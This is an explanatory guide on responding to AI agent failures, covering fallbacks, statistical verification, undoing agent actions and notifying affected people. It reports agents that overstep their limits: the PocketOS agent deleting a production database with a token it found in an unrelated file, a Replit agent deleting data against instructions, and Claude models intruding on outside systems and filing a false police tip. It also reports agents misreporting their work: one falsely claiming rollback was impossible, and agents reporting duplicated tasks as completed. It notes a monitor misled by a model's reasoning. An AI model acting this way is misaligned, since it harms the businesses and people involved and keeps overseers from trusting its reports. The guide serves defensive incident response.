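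When Microsoft retires a model, it can automatically switch deployments to a newer one. This keeps the service running, but the new model may run with prompts written for the old one. For example, standard deployments moved to GPT-5.1 when two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026. Customers who opt out of the switch get an outage instead. For an agent that pays refunds, the outage is safer because staff will notice it at once.

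The version manifest should list each model's retirement date. If m-57 ran on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the retailer could roll back to it only until 22 January 2027. OpenAI's API returns shutdown dates, so a daily job could warn the team when a model in the current release, the previous one or the fallback has less than 60 days left before shutdown.

#### An untested fallback

Many teams name a second model for emergencies but never run it with their current prompts, so switching to it amounts to an untested release. According to 4o4-ai.pages.dev, OpenAI advises developers to rework and test their prompts for GPT-5.5 instead of just swapping it in for an older model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends changing the model name alone only if the old model is GPT-5.4, the prompts are short and explicit, and the work doesn't depend on strict formats or tool-call behaviour that would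 need checking. The refund agent doesn't meet the last condition.

In its summary of Microsoft's guidance, news.baeke.info (2026) warns that a replacement model may leave out data fields or call tools in a different order without raising error rates. The retailer should therefore run its test conversations on the fallback with every release, and keep a prompt adapted to it. Sending the fallback 1% of live traffic would also confirm that its credentials work and its capacity is available, but that share would include only about three long refund conversations a day, too few to replace the tests.

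If a pinned model changes without notice, the deployer has no earlier version to restore. The deployer can try another pinned model or another host, adjust the prompt, and send the provider outputs for the same prompts from before and after the change. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers avoids this problem but has to maintain the servers.

### Verifying the recovery

Suppose the repaired release, m-59, keeps tool results, restores the lookup and has a refund tool that rejects duplicates. The engineers replay 3,000 long refund conversations against a simulated payment system, and no duplicate is paid. If p is the true failure rate, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies:

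(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. With 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The retailer has 320 long refund conversations a day, so a rate of 0.1% means at most one duplicate every three days, or a loss of about $14 a day. A pharmacy could not accept one wrong dose in a thousand answers. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials, so the pharmacy needs a safeguard outside the model, such as a fixed table of doses.

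All of this depends on trials that resemble the failing cases. Short questions about delivery times wouldn't help, because even m-58 passes them. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include only about 24 long ones with refunds. Even if all 24 passed, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 12%, or 38 duplicates a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

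The engineers should first run a sample of the trials on m-58. If m-58 passes too, the trials can't reveal the fault. They should also use 3,000 different conversations, which they can take from the previous ten days of traces. Even good replays trigger faults less often than production does. This fault appeared in 30% of replays but in 50% of live conversations. If the same ratio held for a remaining fault, a limit of 0.1% in replay would mean about 0.17% in production.

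The engineers also need to run the ordinary test conversations on m-57 and m-59 and compare the results one by one, because a clean result on refunds doesn't show that the rest of the agent still works.

### The return to full traffic

The retailer restores m-57 at 11:30 on Thursday but still requires staff to approve refunds. By 14:30 the agent has handled about 40 long refund conversations. Over the same number of conversations, m-58 would have requested around 20 second payments, while m-57 should request one or two. If the count is that low, the person in charge removes the approval requirement, which has cost $320 over the four hours since 10:30.

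The following week, m-59 replaces m-57 in stages. Each conversation stays on the release it started with, so no customer gets a mixture of the two.

| Share of traffic on m-59 | Duration | Long refund conversations | Refunds on m-59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 day | 16 | Staff approve each one |
| 25% | 2 days | 160 | Automatic, with the hourly cut-off |
| 100% | 10 days | 3,200 | Automatic, with the hourly cut-off |

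If any duplicate refund is paid, the team should send all traffic back to m-57. The team should also count the duplicate requests that the refund tool rejects, because otherwise it could miss that the harness is still dropping results. If a healthy release requests a second payment in 5% of long refund conversations, as m-57 did in replay, the team should expect about one such request on the first day, compared with about eight from a release as bad as m-58. Rolling back at four or more requests would wrongly stop a healthy release 0.7% of the time and miss one as bad as m-58 about 1% of the time. Staff approval on that first day takes about three hours of work and costs roughly $96.

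The ten days at full traffic are the watch period. Microsoft considers such periods more important for AI than for ordinary patches, because a model's outputs vary. The team can observe more than 3,000 relevant conversations in that time, so if no duplicate is paid, both live traffic and replays will support the 0.1% limit. The team makes no other changes to the agent during the watch period, because a second change would make any new failure harder to trace.

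As well as counting conversations, the retailer should check that its ten days include customers who came back to an old conversation, because one of the 2026 Claude Code faults appeared only in sessions that users had left idle. It should also keep m-57 ready to run until after the next big sale, which will bring bursts of refunds that ten ordinary days don't.

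## Undoing what an agent has done

Putting m-57 back into service stops new duplicate refunds, but about 134 have already gone out, worth roughly $6,000. After each one, the agent wrote a customer note that mentions a single refund. If it also emailed each customer to confirm a $45 refund, the payment, the email and the note would each need a different repair.

### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

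*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that existed before it. Few actions outside a company's own systems are reversible in this sense, so there also needs to be a category for actions whose effects a new action can offset.

| Class | At the retailer | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | Editing a note, if the system keeps the old text | Changing a setting or a file |
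| Compensable | Paying a refund; emailing a wrong amount | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | Emailing one customer's address to another | Deleting the only copy of a database |

One tool can belong to more than one class. The retailer can correct a wrong amount in an email, but it can't take back a leaked address. The class can also depend on time, because a payment company may cancel a refund in the first hour but refuse the next day. The safest approach is to class each tool by the worst thing it can do. For example, *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats every email as irreversible.

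A team has to do this sorting before giving the agent the tool, because most protections work only if they are in place when the agent acts. The team can't hold back an email that was already sent or restore an old value that was never recorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. It argues that rollback is impossible, even in principle, unless the system records the consequences of each action at the time.

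Sorting actions early also lets developers make some of them easier to undo. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs cloud services. The system rejects any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. If no replacement exists, someone has to decide whether the agent may take the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation in such cases.

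Sorting mistakes can have serious consequences. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, holds emails until the whole task is sure to go ahead. In a test with 500 emails that should never have gone out, it released none. When the researchers deliberately gave emails the wrong class, it released 300.

### Snapshots, journals and versions

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Restoring it discards every change made since, good or bad. If the retailer's last snapshot before m-58 dates from the start of Wednesday, restoring it at 11:30 on Thursday would remove the 134 misleading notes along with about 59,000 others, assuming one note per conversation.

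A write-ahead journal reduces that loss. The database writes each change to the journal before making it, often with the old value. After a crash, it uses the journal to complete the changes it had committed and reverse the rest. Staff can also restore a snapshot and replay the journal up to a chosen moment, such as 14:19 on Wednesday, a minute before the first duplicate. They would still lose the good notes written after 14:19.

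Versioned data keeps every earlier version of each record, so the retailer could repair the 134 notes and leave the others alone. But if an employee has since added a new delivery address to one of those notes, restoring the old text would erase that address. The repair should therefore be a new version that corrects the error and keeps the address.

All three methods work only on data the company controls. The security vendor Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Its general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and other actions outside the company are harder to undo.

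Snapshots can also miss changes inside the company's systems. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) let failed agents alter a set of files and then tried to restore them with Git, the version-control program. An ordinary restore left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git ignores files that nobody has added to it. The work could not continue in any of the 15 trials. A more thorough clean-up let the work continue in 12 of them but did not undo changes to file permissions.

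### Holding an action before it takes effect

An email can be completely undone only before it is sent. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent using Atomix books a flight, a hotel and a car, then tries to email a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but it queues the email and notifies the agent that it has done so. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

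In the same 500-email test, a method that used only compensation let 400 emails go out, and one that restored checkpoints and retried let 200 go out. Two older methods that also hold emails let none go out, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The retailer could hold each confirmation email until its rule on equal refunds has run. This would delay the email by only seconds. Waiting for the nightly match with the payment company would be more thorough but could delay it by a day. In either case, the agent should tell the customer to expect an email, so that the customer can notice if it is never sent.

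Holding back irreversible actions doesn't guarantee that they all succeed or all fail. If a task ends with two emails, the first may go out while the second fails. Atomix can then only retry, stop and record which email was sent.

### Request keys that prevent double execution

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a payment company receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The key matters most when a request times out and the agent can't determine whether the payment went through.

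Checking before retrying doesn't always prevent duplicate actions. Suppose the agent requests a refund at 10:00:00 and gets no answer. At 10:00:40 it checks the list of refunds, finds nothing and requests the refund again. The original request, which was only delayed, goes through at 10:01:30, and the customer receives two refunds.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can rule out an action being carried out twice unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. Since it would have to resend a lost request to finish the task, it will also resend one that was only delayed, and both copies can then take effect.

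Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs. When a check could reveal what had happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs. That rate rose to 56% when the original request was still in transit, and to 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Overall, letting every action accept an idempotency key lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because the agents used keys when they were available. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so responders can't rely on those reports to find duplicates.

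Idempotency keys help only if the outside service honours them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) paired each run that had a fault with an otherwise identical run without one, and measured recovery only in pairs where the agent completed the task in the fault-free run. In one test, the outside action succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Two commercial models recovered in 33% of these cases when only some services honoured keys, and in 97% when all did.

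On four tasks where a fault interrupted a change made up of several parts, recovery with keys was 0%. Checking the state before retrying raised it to 26%, but all the successes came from one task, where the agent could see which part was already complete.

The retailer also has to choose the right key. Under m-58 the model requested the refund twice, as calls r-1 and r-2, so keys based on the call identifier would have differed and both refunds would have gone through. UndoBench bases its keys on the task and the content of the request. Those keys would have matched, but they would also block the second refund for a customer who returned two identical shirts. A better key would identify what the refund is for, such as "order 5518, returned item 1".

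### How resuming from a checkpoint can repeat an action

A checkpoint saves the state of a run so that the agent can continue from there after a crash. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. However, no checkpoint can restore a payment company's records to an earlier state.

Suppose the harness pays a refund and then saves a checkpoint. If the server crashes between the two steps, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. If the harness records the refund as paid before paying it, a crash can leave the customer with no refund. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that no ordering of the two steps solves the problem, and recommends transactions, request keys or lasting records of outside actions.

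A key meant to block duplicate requests can still fail after a restore, because the model may word the same request differently. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents made different tool calls, which got past the duplicate checks. If the agent requests a $45 refund and then, after the restore, requests $50 to include postage, a key based on the request's content changes, but a key based on the returned item stays the same. *ACRFence* proposes using a second model to compare each new irreversible call with the earlier ones, but that model can also make mistakes.

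Before resuming a run, responders should ask each outside service about every action since the checkpoint, and add the answers to the restored context.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

A saga, a method from database research in the 1980s, pairs each step of a task with a compensating action. If the task fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For order 5518, the pairs are:

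| Step | What the agent did | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid the duplicate refund, p-902 | Ask the payment company to reverse p-902 |
| 2 | Emailed the customer to confirm a $45 refund | Email a correction |
| 3 | Wrote the note "Refunded $45 for order 5518" | Write a corrected note |

If the retailer undid the steps in strict reverse order, it would first correct the note to say that it had reversed the second refund, then email the customer to say the same, and only then ask the payment company for the reversal. If the payment company refused because the money had already reached the customer's bank, the corrected note and the second email would both be wrong, and the retailer couldn't take back the email.

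Reverse order fails here because both corrections depend on whether the reversal succeeds. A safer order leaves the email, which is the hardest to undo, until the end:

1. Mark the note as under review, so that the agent doesn't rely on it.
2. Ask the payment company to reverse p-902. This request needs its own key, or a retry could take $45 from the customer twice.
3. If the company refuses, record p-902 as unresolved and assign it to a named person, who either asks the customer to return the money or writes it off.
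4. Once the outcome is settled, write the final note and send one accurate email.

The software also has to report failed compensations clearly. The RAC system (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*) stops at the first failed compensation and reports an error, so any remaining actions are not undone. Atomix labels each effect as clean, leaked or unresolved. These labels are more useful to the retailer because it has 134 cases. If the payment company reverses 100 refunds and refuses 34, staff need a list of those 34, which are worth $1,530.

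### Research systems that give agents undo

| System | How it undoes actions | Main result | Cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Records each command and the earlier state, then reverses them if the service gets worse | Repaired at least 1.5 times as many cloud failures as earlier agents | Only one agent can make changes at a time |
| Atomix | Cancels what it can and holds what it can't | 57% of tasks ended cleanly when 30% of tool calls had faults | Microseconds per call |
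| Cordon | Works on a separate copy of the files and holds outside actions | Work could continue after all 15 rollbacks | 4 milliseconds per rollback; tasks took 23% longer with human approval |
| RAC | Logs tool calls and runs compensating actions in reverse | Succeeded on 97% to 100% of customer-service tasks | 1.3 to 3.6 times as many tokens as a plain agent |

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by scoring the service's condition before and after. The score is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, so lower is better. In one example from Chen and colleagues' paper, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it settles at 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and the system undoes the change. The method works only if the undo restores the earlier state exactly,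 which the researchers acknowledge is difficult when a repair affects application data or outside services.

Atomix succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Restoring a checkpoint and trying again succeeded on 16, while six other methods succeeded on between 0% and 7%. Atomix's advantage over restoring and retrying is therefore that it prevents wrong emails. Like Khan's gate, Atomix and Cordon control only the actions that pass through them.

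RAC performs worst on tasks that are hardest to undo. In one test, the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. A plain agent never did. If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it assumes that the action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless actions such as printing would not raise errors, but it also means that RAC would give no warning when it can't undo a mistaken email.

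A system can also run far more compensations than it needs. When Perera and colleagues removed the usage limits from SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans recovery with a language model, it ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on one problem. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it, so the original might behave differently.

These systems start an undo when a tool fails, a check rejects the plan or the service's condition worsens. None of that happened under m-58, so they would not have undone the retailer's duplicates without another detector, such as the retailer's rule on equal refunds or the plain-language checks in AIR.

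### Cleaning memory and search indexes

If a customer asks on Friday about an unexpected $45, the agent may rely on a misleading note, tell the customer that the retailer made only one refund, and write a second note that repeats the error.

*Always-On Agents* distinguishes correcting a stored fact from undoing a payment, but a company may have to do both after the same failure. The retailer can find the affected notes through their conversation identifiers and version manifests. The clean-up takes five steps:

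1. **Select the suspect notes.** In the 21.5 hours it was live, m-58 handled about 35,800 conversations. About 290 were long and involved a refund, so staff start with those. They then check other long conversations, because the harness also dropped the results of other tools.
2. **Hide those notes from the agent.** The agent can work without a note for a day more safely than with a false one.
3. **Find the copies.** The traces show which later conversations had a suspect note in their input. If one note in ten leads to another, the 290 become about 320.
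4. **Rebuild each note from its source.** Facts about payments should come from the payment company's records. For facts that only the customer supplied, such as a preferred delivery day, staff can have m-57 write a new note from the transcript, and check a sample. If no source survives, they should delete the note.
5. **Keep the old versions where the agent can't read them.** Investigators and customers may still have questions about them.

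Deleting a note may not remove it from a search index, which holds its own copy of the text. If the retailer knows which entries are false, it can remove them by identifier and add the corrected versions. If the index does not record where its entries came from, it is safer to build a new one from documents that staff have checked, using the same embedding model that converts the queries. The old index can stay in service until the new one is ready if staff hide the entries they know to be false.

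Before switching to the new index, staff should search for several of the false statements and confirm that none appear in the results. They should also compare the number of indexed documents with the number in the source, since a rebuild can silently leave some out. They should then record the new build number in the version manifest.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. About 30 hours later, the founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

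The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's interface carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation.

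The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were still paying through Stripe, the payment company, but were missing from the restored database. Crane expected fixing that mismatch to take weeks.

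Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and the lack of delay but differs on other points.

| Question | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower powers? | No, every token had full control | Yes, but the process did not make the right choice obvious |
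| Were there other backups? | Railway could not say whether recovery was possible | Railway kept separate copies offsite in case of disaster |
| What came back? | Data from three months earlier | All the data |

The accounts of the backups are compatible, since Crane was describing the backups that customers could see, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made backups look unavailable. They disagree more directly about tokens, since Abdelwahab describes a type of token that customers can limit to one project and environment. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway considered the data restored.

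Later reports add details that neither first-hand account contains. Aquino (2026) interviewed Crane and writes in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which would help explain the mistake. When asked for a reason, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but like any model's explanation, it needs to be checked against other evidence. The best evidence is the recorded command, which shows what the agent deleted and with whose authority.

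Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface and now also delays deleting the backups.

#### Two other deletions

In July 2025, an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing it. Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Responders should therefore check with the hosting platform before accepting an agent's statement that data is gone.

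After the PocketOS case, a children's science-education business asked Railway for a similar rescue in a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of failure. The command in the new case had deleted tables inside a database and left the volume in place. Such a command can look like any other change to the data to a hosting company.

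### Backups the agent cannot reach

Crane's visible backups failed because one token could delete both the data and the copies. Teams should therefore keep backups in a separate account and store that account's credentials off any machine the agent uses. Permanently deleting a backup should require a second person or a waiting period. Teams should also search the agent's machines for forgotten tokens.

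A live copy that updates within seconds helps when a server fails, but not when an agent deletes data by mistake, because the copy repeats the deletion. A copy delayed by 48 hours helps if someone notices the deletion within minutes, as Crane did, but not if false notes go unnoticed for 60 days. The retailer could keep hourly copies for two days and daily copies for 90 days, for a total of 138 copies.

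Two targets determine what kind of backup a company needs. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data it can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long it can wait for the system to be restored. PocketOS first got back a system that was missing three months of data, and more than 30 hours after the deletion it still did not know whether it would recover the rest.

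The retailer can set different targets for different data:

| Data | Loss tolerated | Time to restore | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund records | None | 1 hour | Copy each entry to a second account before confirming the refund |
| Customer notes | 15 minutes | 4 hours | Hourly snapshots, plus a journal copied every 15 minutes |
| Search index | All of it | 1 day | Rebuild from the source documents |

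Losing 15 minutes of notes would affect about 420 conversations, and staff could rebuild those notes from the traces. A missing refund record is more serious because the agent might pay the same refund again. The restore times are guesses until the retailer tests them in restore drills. If the retailer relies on its hosting company's emergency copies, it should also get a restore time in writing, because Railway had given Crane no answer after 30 hours.

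## Finding and informing the people affected

The invented retailer can correct a payment or a note only if it knows which customer was involved. Identifying the customers affected by 134 duplicates from a single day takes an afternoon. But if nobody notices the fault for five days, the agent will have handled 200,000 conversations and paid 800 wrong refunds, worth $36,000.

### Searching the conversations

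To find the people affected, the team needs a written definition of the failure, precise enough that two people reading the same trace would agree on whether it counts. "Two refunds paid for one returned item, both requested by the agent, since release m-58 went live" is precise enough, but "the agent made a mistake with a refund" is too loose. The team also has to decide whether to count refunds or customers, because 800 refunds may belong to fewer than 800 customers. The search should include traces from some days before the first known case, in case there are earlier ones.

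Suppose the retailer searches with a text classifier, a model that reads each trace and flags those that seem to fit the definition. It flags 90% of the conversations with wrong refunds and 1% of the others.

| | Calculation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 0.90 × 800 | 720 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.01 × 199,200 | 1,992 |
| Total flagged | 720 + 1,992 | 2,712 |
| Missed | 0.10 × 800 | 80 |

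Only 27% of the flags are correct, so if the retailer wrote to everyone on the list, it would tell almost 2,000 people about a mistake that never affected them. Reading all 2,712 conversations would take 181 hours at four minutes each.

Staff should first read a random sample of 200 flagged conversations. About 53 will be correctly flagged, which implies roughly 720 on the whole list, with a margin of error of about 160. If only five were correctly flagged, they would need to improve the classifier or the definition before reading any more.

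The number of missed cases, 80 in this example, is harder to estimate. They make up about one in 2,500 of the 197,288 conversations the classifier did not flag, so a random sample of 1,000 has a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. By the 3 ÷ n rule, finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 590 missed refunds, so the retailer could not use that result to claim that it had found nearly everyone.

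Sampling works much better in the slice where the fault occurs. Over five days there are 1,600 long refund conversations under m-58. The classifier doesn't flag about 872 of them, including all 80 missed cases. A random 200 of the 872 would contain about 18 wrong refunds, which gives an estimate of 78 missed cases, with a range of roughly 48 to 109. Reading all 872 would take 58 hours, but would also give the retailer the affected customers' names. Staff should still read some conversations from outside the slice, in case the fault takes a form that the engineers haven't recognised.

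A second list of cases, collected another way, gives another estimate of the total. Suppose 40 customers reported a double refund themselves, and the classifier had flagged 36 of those cases. That suggests it catches 90% of cases, so with 720 confirmed, the estimated total is 720 ÷ 0.9 = 800. This method assumes that the classifier is equally likely to catch reported and unreported cases. But a text classifier can more easily find cases where the customer complained in the same conversation. If it caught 39 of the 40 for that reason, the estimate would fall to 738, which would miss 62 wrong refunds if the true total were 800.

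### Searching the business records

The retailer can skip all of this for the double refunds. It can run the reconciliation that works as a nightly check over all five days, and the 800 payments left without a matching returned item are the duplicates. The query takes minutes and lists the order, amount and payment number for each. Staff only have to check orders where the warehouse may have failed to record a return.

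When a team defines a failure, it should identify which record outside the agent the failure must have changed, such as a booking, a stock count, a prescription or a log of sent emails. A database query may then find the people affected better than a model would, though teams often try a model first because the failure came from one.

Some failures don't change any such record. If the agent told customers the wrong returns deadline, the retailer could look for customers who asked the agent about the deadline and whose returns the warehouse then refused as late. That would find people who sent something back and lost money but miss those who believed the agent and never tried, so the retailer would still have to search the conversations. Both searches are limited to the records the company still has.

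### Anthropic's reviews of its transcripts, July to October 2026

Anthropic had to search a far larger collection of text for its own incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later and stopped all of them the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

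The three incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. In one incident, software that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems. A report that counted only runs, only organisations or only systems could easily mislead readers about the extent of the incidents.

Anthropic explained on 9 September that its first search was incomplete because staff had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

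Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security and records from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When those affected heard |
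|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions during security tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation that Anthropic had not yet reached |
| Fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate the scan's detection rate precisely. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The team also designed the scan knowing about these incidents, which probably made them easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic advises caution about absolute rates from a single model grader, since its staff could not check every output by hand. It also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the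 monitor to classify the systems as simulated. A search based on an agent's actions avoids that problem.

#### How late the discoveries were

Nobody outside Anthropic reported the first three incidents. The two organisations Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular, the company that built the tests, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs are the closest equivalent here to the retailer's payment records, because they record connections to outside systems regardless of what the model wrote about them.

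Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of runs, for example, would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

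Members of Congress criticised the delay in a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, noting that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. The criticism is fair as far as detection goes, and the fourth incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months, strengthens it. But once Anthropic started looking, it identified the three incidents within a day and contacted the organisations on the following Monday.

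Reporting quickly led Anthropic to publish an assessment it later withdrew. The July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Anthropic could have published the July facts about who was affected and left the question of motive open, because those facts did not depend on the models' motives.

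#### The false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four categories of less serious cases. In one, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, and some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US. The company says the cases it had found so far had minimal impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

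One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, used the form to send a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited several actions, such as logging in or entering personal data, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

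The police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in their records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Anthropic could tell from its transcript that the form had been sent, but only the police could find out whether anyone had acted on it. A company often needs the recipient's help to learn how far the harm went, which is a practical reason to notify the recipient early.

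The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to give notice of it. Better detection would have saved far more time than faster notification. But nine days is hard to justify for a false statement in a murder case, when Anthropic already knew which site had received it. In July, Anthropic had taken three days to contact the organisations affected.

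Outside testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found another group of cases. On 4 August, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in its security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute could read all 43 transcripts in full, so it did not have to estimate how many cases a search had missed.

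### Choosing a remedy

A correction should go to everyone who may still act on the false information, through a channel they are likely to read. Correcting the text on a website is not enough, because a parent who wrote down the wrong dose last week may not visit the page again.

People who lost money need to be repaid, including for costs that followed from the mistake. If the agent wrongly refused a $45 refund and the customer then paid $8 to send a second parcel, the retailer owes $53. In the double refunds, the retailer lost the money and has to decide whether to ask for it back. If asking takes ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, each request costs $5, so the retailer recovers more than it spends if more than one customer in nine returns the $45. But some customers will have spent the money in good faith, and the goodwill lost by asking may be worth more than the money recovered.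 Whatever the retailer decides, it should treat customers in the same position alike.

If the agent made a decision about a person, such as whether to refuse a claim or close an account, a human should decide the case again. The reviewer needs the original evidence and the authority to reach a different result, and should form a view before reading the agent's. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Reviewing 300 refused claims at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, so staff should start with the people who would be harmed most by waiting.

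The retailer must also decide what to do about affected people it can't identify. It could write to all 1,600 customers in the slice, which would reach everyone affected but also 800 people who weren't. That would cause needless worry over a $45 overpayment. But if the pharmacy's system stated a wrong dose, the pharmacy should warn everyone who asked about the medicine, because an unnecessary warning does far less harm than a missed one.

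### What a useful notice contains

A notice should let the reader work out what happened to them and what to do next. For a duplicate refund that the retailer has written off, it might read:

> On 14 May our automated support agent refunded you $45 twice for order 5518. Our email mentioned only one payment. You can keep the second payment, and you don't need to do anything. We have corrected our record of your order. If anything else the agent told you seems wrong, you can call the number on your receipt and a member of staff will check it.

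The notice gives the date, order and amount so the customer can check them against a bank statement. It mentions that an automated agent made the mistake, because the customer may have relied on other answers from the same conversation. It leaves out the harness and the model, which would not help the customer.

If the retailer does want the money back, its message to customers will look like a common fraud. The message should contain no payment link and tell customers to log in to their account as usual, where they can find the same notice. Staff who answer the phone need to know about the message before it goes out.

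An organisation needs different details from those a customer needs. To find the event in its own logs, it needs the exact time and time zone, the address the traffic came from, and the text or files involved. Anthropic supplied technical indicators of this kind when it notified PyPI, a public registry of software packages.

A company often has to send the first notice before its investigation ends. In that case, it should separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and say when it will send the next update. For example, a retailer that has found 720 cases and estimates that another 80 exist should give both numbers.

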